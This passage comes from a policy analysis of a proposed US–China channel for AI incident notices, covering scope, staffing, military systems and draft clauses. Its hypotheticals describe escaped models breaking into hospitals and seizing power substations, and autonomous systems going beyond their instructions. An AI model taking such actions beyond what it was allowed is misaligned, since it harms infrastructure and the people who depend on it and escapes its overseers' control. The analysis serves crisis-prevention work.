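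| Military AI | Beijing asks how the US Navy's software identifies targets | Defence channels |

The proposal discussed before the September summit was broader. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, it could have included warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about autonomous actions, possibly by a military drone, that might look like an attack. The final texts mention neither type of warning.

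### Fewer concessions to bargain over

MacCarthy and Schonander argued for narrow talks on AI in July 2026, before the two governments had agreed on a channel. They think each side should explain how it tests models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how it reduces them. The two sides would not negotiate, so neither would adopt a safety measure in exchange for one from the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this approach "parallel".

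Before Biden and Xi issued their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, each government already wanted humans to control the decision to use them, so the two sides only had to negotiate when and how to say so. Some incident notices would also serve interests the sender already had. Beijing, for example, would have its own reasons to explain an accidental break-in at an American hospital, since the explanation might prevent retaliation. But a notice that exposed a secret model could harm the sender more than it helped, and a government might send it only if it expected similar notices in return. A duty to notify would therefore require some bargaining, even if the wider dialogue did not.

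Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. MacCarthy and Schonander say he wants broader safety agreements, which would probably slow Chinese AI development somewhat and put mild limits on American models as well. Such limits might prevent an accident, whereas a notice only reports one after it happens.

McGuire agrees that the talks should leave out export controls, even though he wants the United States to tighten them. MacCarthy and Schonander would also avoid pressing China to restrict models that anyone can download, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies. They would not discuss Chinese access to the most advanced American models either, since few politicians in Washington would accept it.

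The 2024 talks in Geneva support these exclusions. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese delegates tried to reverse American limits on technology exports and proposed joint research instead. The talks produced no agreement. By contrast, American and Soviet negotiators quickly agreed in 1988 to notify each other of missile launches once they had separated the issue from the talks on weapons limits.

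Mutual limits also look unlikely for now. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a treaty was unlikely. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris points out that the Senate would have to ratify a treaty and that nobody can yet verify whether China has stopped developing AI. A notice can be useful without such verification, because the victim can check it against its own records.

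### Technical staff who can speak plainly

MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the failure in Geneva on mismatched delegations. American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander worry that this could happen again, because China was rumoured to be considering Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, for the new dialogue. They recommend that each side send both senior officials and people who understand the models.

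Limiting the channel to operational safety should make it easier to choose the right people, since a government that has to answer questions about network addresses has little reason to send a trade negotiator. The American and Soviet navies had some success with this approach in their annual reviews.

However, naval officers command the ships they discuss, whereas government AI specialists do not run the companies' models, so the specialists can speak plainly only about what the companies have told them. Al-Sayed adds that a channel between governments could hide failures for which a developer is responsible. The draft notice for the Medicare case has this weakness because it withholds the company's name. Keeping the name from a foreign government is reasonable as long as a regulator at home can investigate the company, but American regulators have little power to do so.

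Al-Sayed also thinks short, formatted notices could push governments to deal with technical and organisational questions they have neglected. For instance, an official who has to enter when a developer discovered an incident will soon want a law requiring developers to record it.

### Survival through political quarrels

Godek and Elmgren cite the MMCA, the US–China agreement on military safety at sea, to argue that a narrow dialogue is easier to sustain. Through their proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, the two governments would agree on definitions, share routine information, set up procedures for incident notices, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee specialised subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity staff, and people from industry. The governments would introduce the arrangement in phases.

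This structure would connect the channel with the dialogue, which the September texts leave separate. The same officials could define an "incident", use the definition in a notice and correct it after a review. But they could also spend years on definitions before anyone sent a notice. A short provisional list of events would let officials start sending notices while the experts continued their discussions.

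The MMCA has lasted since 1998, but its narrow scope did not protect it from politics. China cancelled MMCA meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that China also suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change. Climate change has little to do with Taiwan or the armed forces, so choosing a civilian subject did not protect those talks either.

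A recent dispute over chips had a better outcome. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting still promised more cooperation on AI. But such promises are easy to make, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warm welcome of Trump as an attempt to stop further American restrictions. Beijing also could not have suspended the channel, because it was not yet operating.

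Limiting the channel to operational safety makes disputes within it less likely, but can't protect it from disputes that start elsewhere. Written notices offer better protection because they don't depend on a meeting.

Regular contact might also help. *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. If a narrow remit excluded almost everything, the staff would have few messages with which to form that habit. Karson and Koh deal with this by combining a narrow scope with regular exchanges outside emergencies.

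### When nobody knows whether it was an attack

Suppose a Chinese power company loses control of several substations to commands coming from servers that an American AI company rents. The American duty officer knows only that the company was testing a model that night. If the agreement excludes attacks, the officer may have to rule out an attack before sending a notice, and Beijing would hear nothing while it was deciding how to respond.

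Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution has warned that an autonomous system could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack, according to *The Straits Times*. LaRoche raised the same problem about agents in sensitive infrastructure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

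Automated defences could make the confusion worse. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes how one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity without waiting for a human. The other country could mistake this response for a deliberate attack and retaliate. In the power company example, Washington might then have to explain an accident while asking about a Chinese counterattack.

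Such a mistake could be especially dangerous if the model reached a network that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. Al-Sayed points out that American nuclear policy suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences. A government that thought its nuclear command was under attack would have little time to wait for a company's investigation.

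Supporters of a narrow channel can answer much of this objection by barring accusations but still covering events that may turn out to be attacks. A 2015 agreement shows why the channel's terms should not depend on intent. The United States and China promised not to support the theft of trade secrets through hacking if its purpose was to give their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, and notes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A channel for "accidents" would require the same judgement, and officials would have to make it within hours.

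A government could still use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, but it could also do so through an embassy or at a press conference. The victim can keep its defences up while it checks the claims in a notice.

### Military systems

According to War on the Rocks (2026), the AI error about a Chinese ship's cargo occurred in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. That error did not require a powerful or malicious AI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could reinforce leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation. A channel that covered only escaped models would not address these dangers.

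Military subjects may also be easier to discuss than supporters of a civilian channel assume. Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in US–China dialogues and six people involved in unofficial expert talks on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue from 1 to 5 on the chance of meaningful progress and on importance. The former officials gave a better than even chance of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The people from the unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

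The groups were tiny, and Kimmel found the participants mostly through professional contacts. The poll also asked about talks rather than incident notices. Still, it does not support the idea that a topic becomes easier simply because it is civilian. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023, also proposed a narrow agenda that gave priority to military uses of AI, including how rigorously each side should test systems before deploying them. It would have excluded export controls and domestic surveillance.

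Whether the two countries should report military errors over the AI channel is much less clear. In the ship case, someone caught the mistake before the interception, so the Chinese crew had no hostile act to misinterpret. Beijing would have learned from a notice that an American analyst had relied on a faulty chatbot. If the aircraft had reached the ship, the crew would have needed to know what the pilots intended, and they could have learned that sooner from a radio call than from a message between civilian agencies.

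Discussions about testing and human checks are the best place to prevent such errors. But the channel should still cover a military system that its operators can't recall, such as a hacking program spreading through another country's hospitals. The victim needs the same technical help whether the program came from a company or an army. If the text excluded every military system, officials would have to establish who owned the program before offering that help.

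### The race and false reassurance

War on the Rocks treats both the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other's actions. It points out that neither would restrain AI development or change which country is ahead. For example, a company could promptly report every escaped model and still build a more dangerous one the next month.

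Other critics object to cooperation itself. Matthew Kroenig calls cooperation with China on AI control a fantasy and wants Washington to push ahead until it can trust Beijing, according to a one-line summary of his *Foreign Policy* article in Homeland Security News Wire's *WORLD ROUNDUP Trump's Axis of Ignorance*. This objection is stronger against mutual limits than against incident notices, because the United States could lose its lead if it restricted its models and China cheated, but would give away much less by reporting a break-in without describing the model's abilities.

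Incident notices might eventually make limits on AI development easier to negotiate. The Harris brothers expect that only a deadly accident would bring Trump and Xi together to stop the most dangerous AI development. Jeremie Harris gives the hypothetical example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. After such an accident, officials who had already exchanged notices would at least know whom to call and which failures had happened before.

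Incident notices might also help the two governments recognise a dangerous pattern earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology has developed a method for detecting early signs of loss of control, based on how intelligence agencies look for warnings of a crisis. Kelly and colleagues describe presenting it in Shanghai and Beijing. The notices could supply data for such a method, but nobody has tested whether that would lead to stronger rules. Handling small accidents well could instead make governments less worried and delay those rules.

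This false reassurance is a danger. Kimmel observes that both governments may want to talk without acting, perhaps to have something to announce after a summit or to appear responsible. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. The Defense Telephone Link had existed for fifteen years when China's defence minister refused an American call in 2023. China-US Focus cites the problems with earlier crisis lines as a reason to doubt the value of an AI hotline.

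Publishing a few figures each year would make it harder to overstate the channel's success. The governments could report how many notices each sent, how long after the developer discovered an incident they sent the notice, and how many incidents the victims found first. If victims discovered most of the break-ins themselves, officials could hardly claim that the channel was giving early warning. The governments could publish these figures without revealing anything about a model's abilities.

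### Who should run the channel

Karson and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge, because they think military contacts are more likely to stop during a political quarrel. Godek and Elmgren would include military and non-military subgroups in their dialogue and adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a separate military hotline. An analysis in the American magazine The National Interest argues that military officers and technical experts, not just diplomats, should take part in direct communications.

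The past suspensions do not clearly support putting civilians in charge of the channel, because civilian talks stopped too. Also, nobody was offering a comparable civilian AI line when the defence line failed in 2023.

A better reason for civilians to handle the first notice is that most of the facts will come from private companies and victims, and a victim such as a hospital needs technical help more than a conversation with a military officer. A message from a civilian office is also less likely to look like a threat.

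After a break-in at a military network, the victim's government will want to know whether the other country's armed forces were responsible. A civilian official, such as one in the foreign ministry, may not know about secret operations and could unknowingly give a false assurance. The first notice should therefore relay what the company has reported and leave any assurance about the armed forces to someone who can give it.

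A civilian office could run the channel around the clock, with a named military liaison in each country. Each liaison would receive every notice involving a military or nuclear network and take part in the later review, but could not delay a notice. The text should also specify that suspending military meetings does not suspend civilian notices. Beijing could still break off both, but it would have to decide on each separately.

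### Clauses that would soften the limits

Drafters can keep the remit narrow and still allow for uncertain, military or unforeseen events. The table gives three possible clauses.

| Clause | Possible wording | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained events | "A government gives notice even if the cause is unknown. A notice neither admits nor assigns blame." | Officials can send a warning before they have ruled out an attack | The recipient may not believe the notice |
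| Handover | "If an incident may involve a military network, either duty officer alerts the defence line. The technical exchange continues." | People who can speak for the armed forces learn of the danger | Nobody may answer the defence line |
| Scheduled review | "Each year, both governments list the incidents this agreement missed and decide whether to add them." | The list of events can change with the technology | Either government can refuse every addition |

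The clause on unexplained events, adapted from the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, needs a second part for the period after investigators find the cause. If they find evidence that a government ordered the operation, diplomats should handle the question of blame. The victim's engineers would still need to know which passwords the attackers had copied and whether the program was running elsewhere. The agreement should not excuse a guilty government from answering, though it might refuse anyway.

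Under the handover clause, technical staff keep their own line open after alerting the Defense Telephone Link. The other side may be slow to accept a call on that link or may refuse it, so the two countries could lose all contact if the technical staff stopped talking as soon as they sent the alert. The clause could also require duty officers to alert the leaders' staff if nobody answered the defence line within two hours.

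Even a quick handover could be too slow for an exchange between automated systems. Sisson's proposal addresses this danger more directly by allowing only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Because that rule concerns military conduct, officials would have to negotiate it outside a channel for operational safety. According to Bessent, the two leaders themselves discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen.

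The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers show that reviewing a channel's remit is both useful and risky. The American and Soviet governments created them in 1987, and in 2013 their role expanded to cover crises involving computer networks, according to War on the Rocks. That expansion took 26 years, which would be far too long for AI. In 2016, Barack Obama used the hotline with Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A broader channel can therefore end up carrying accusations. These may be necessary, but they would make it harder to keep discussions on a technical AI channel calm.

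A first review after six months would catch early mistakes, and yearly reviews could follow. Meetings alone are not enough, since India and Pakistan provided for yearly consultations on their missile agreement but still had not added cruise missiles by 2022. Each government should therefore have to explain in writing why it rejects a proposed addition. Existing duties should stay in force while the two governments disagree, or one side could use the review to shut the channel down. The reviews should consider only new kinds of incident, so that Beijing cannot use them to reopen the dispute over chip exports.

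Officials could prepare for each review with an exercise. China-US Focus calls simulations of AI-related conflicts especially valuable in unofficial talks between experts. The two governments could send a fictional incident through the channel, such as a model of unknown ownership entering a port's control system, and see whether the duty officers agreed on who should give notice. If they did not, the drafters could correct the text before a real incident occurred.
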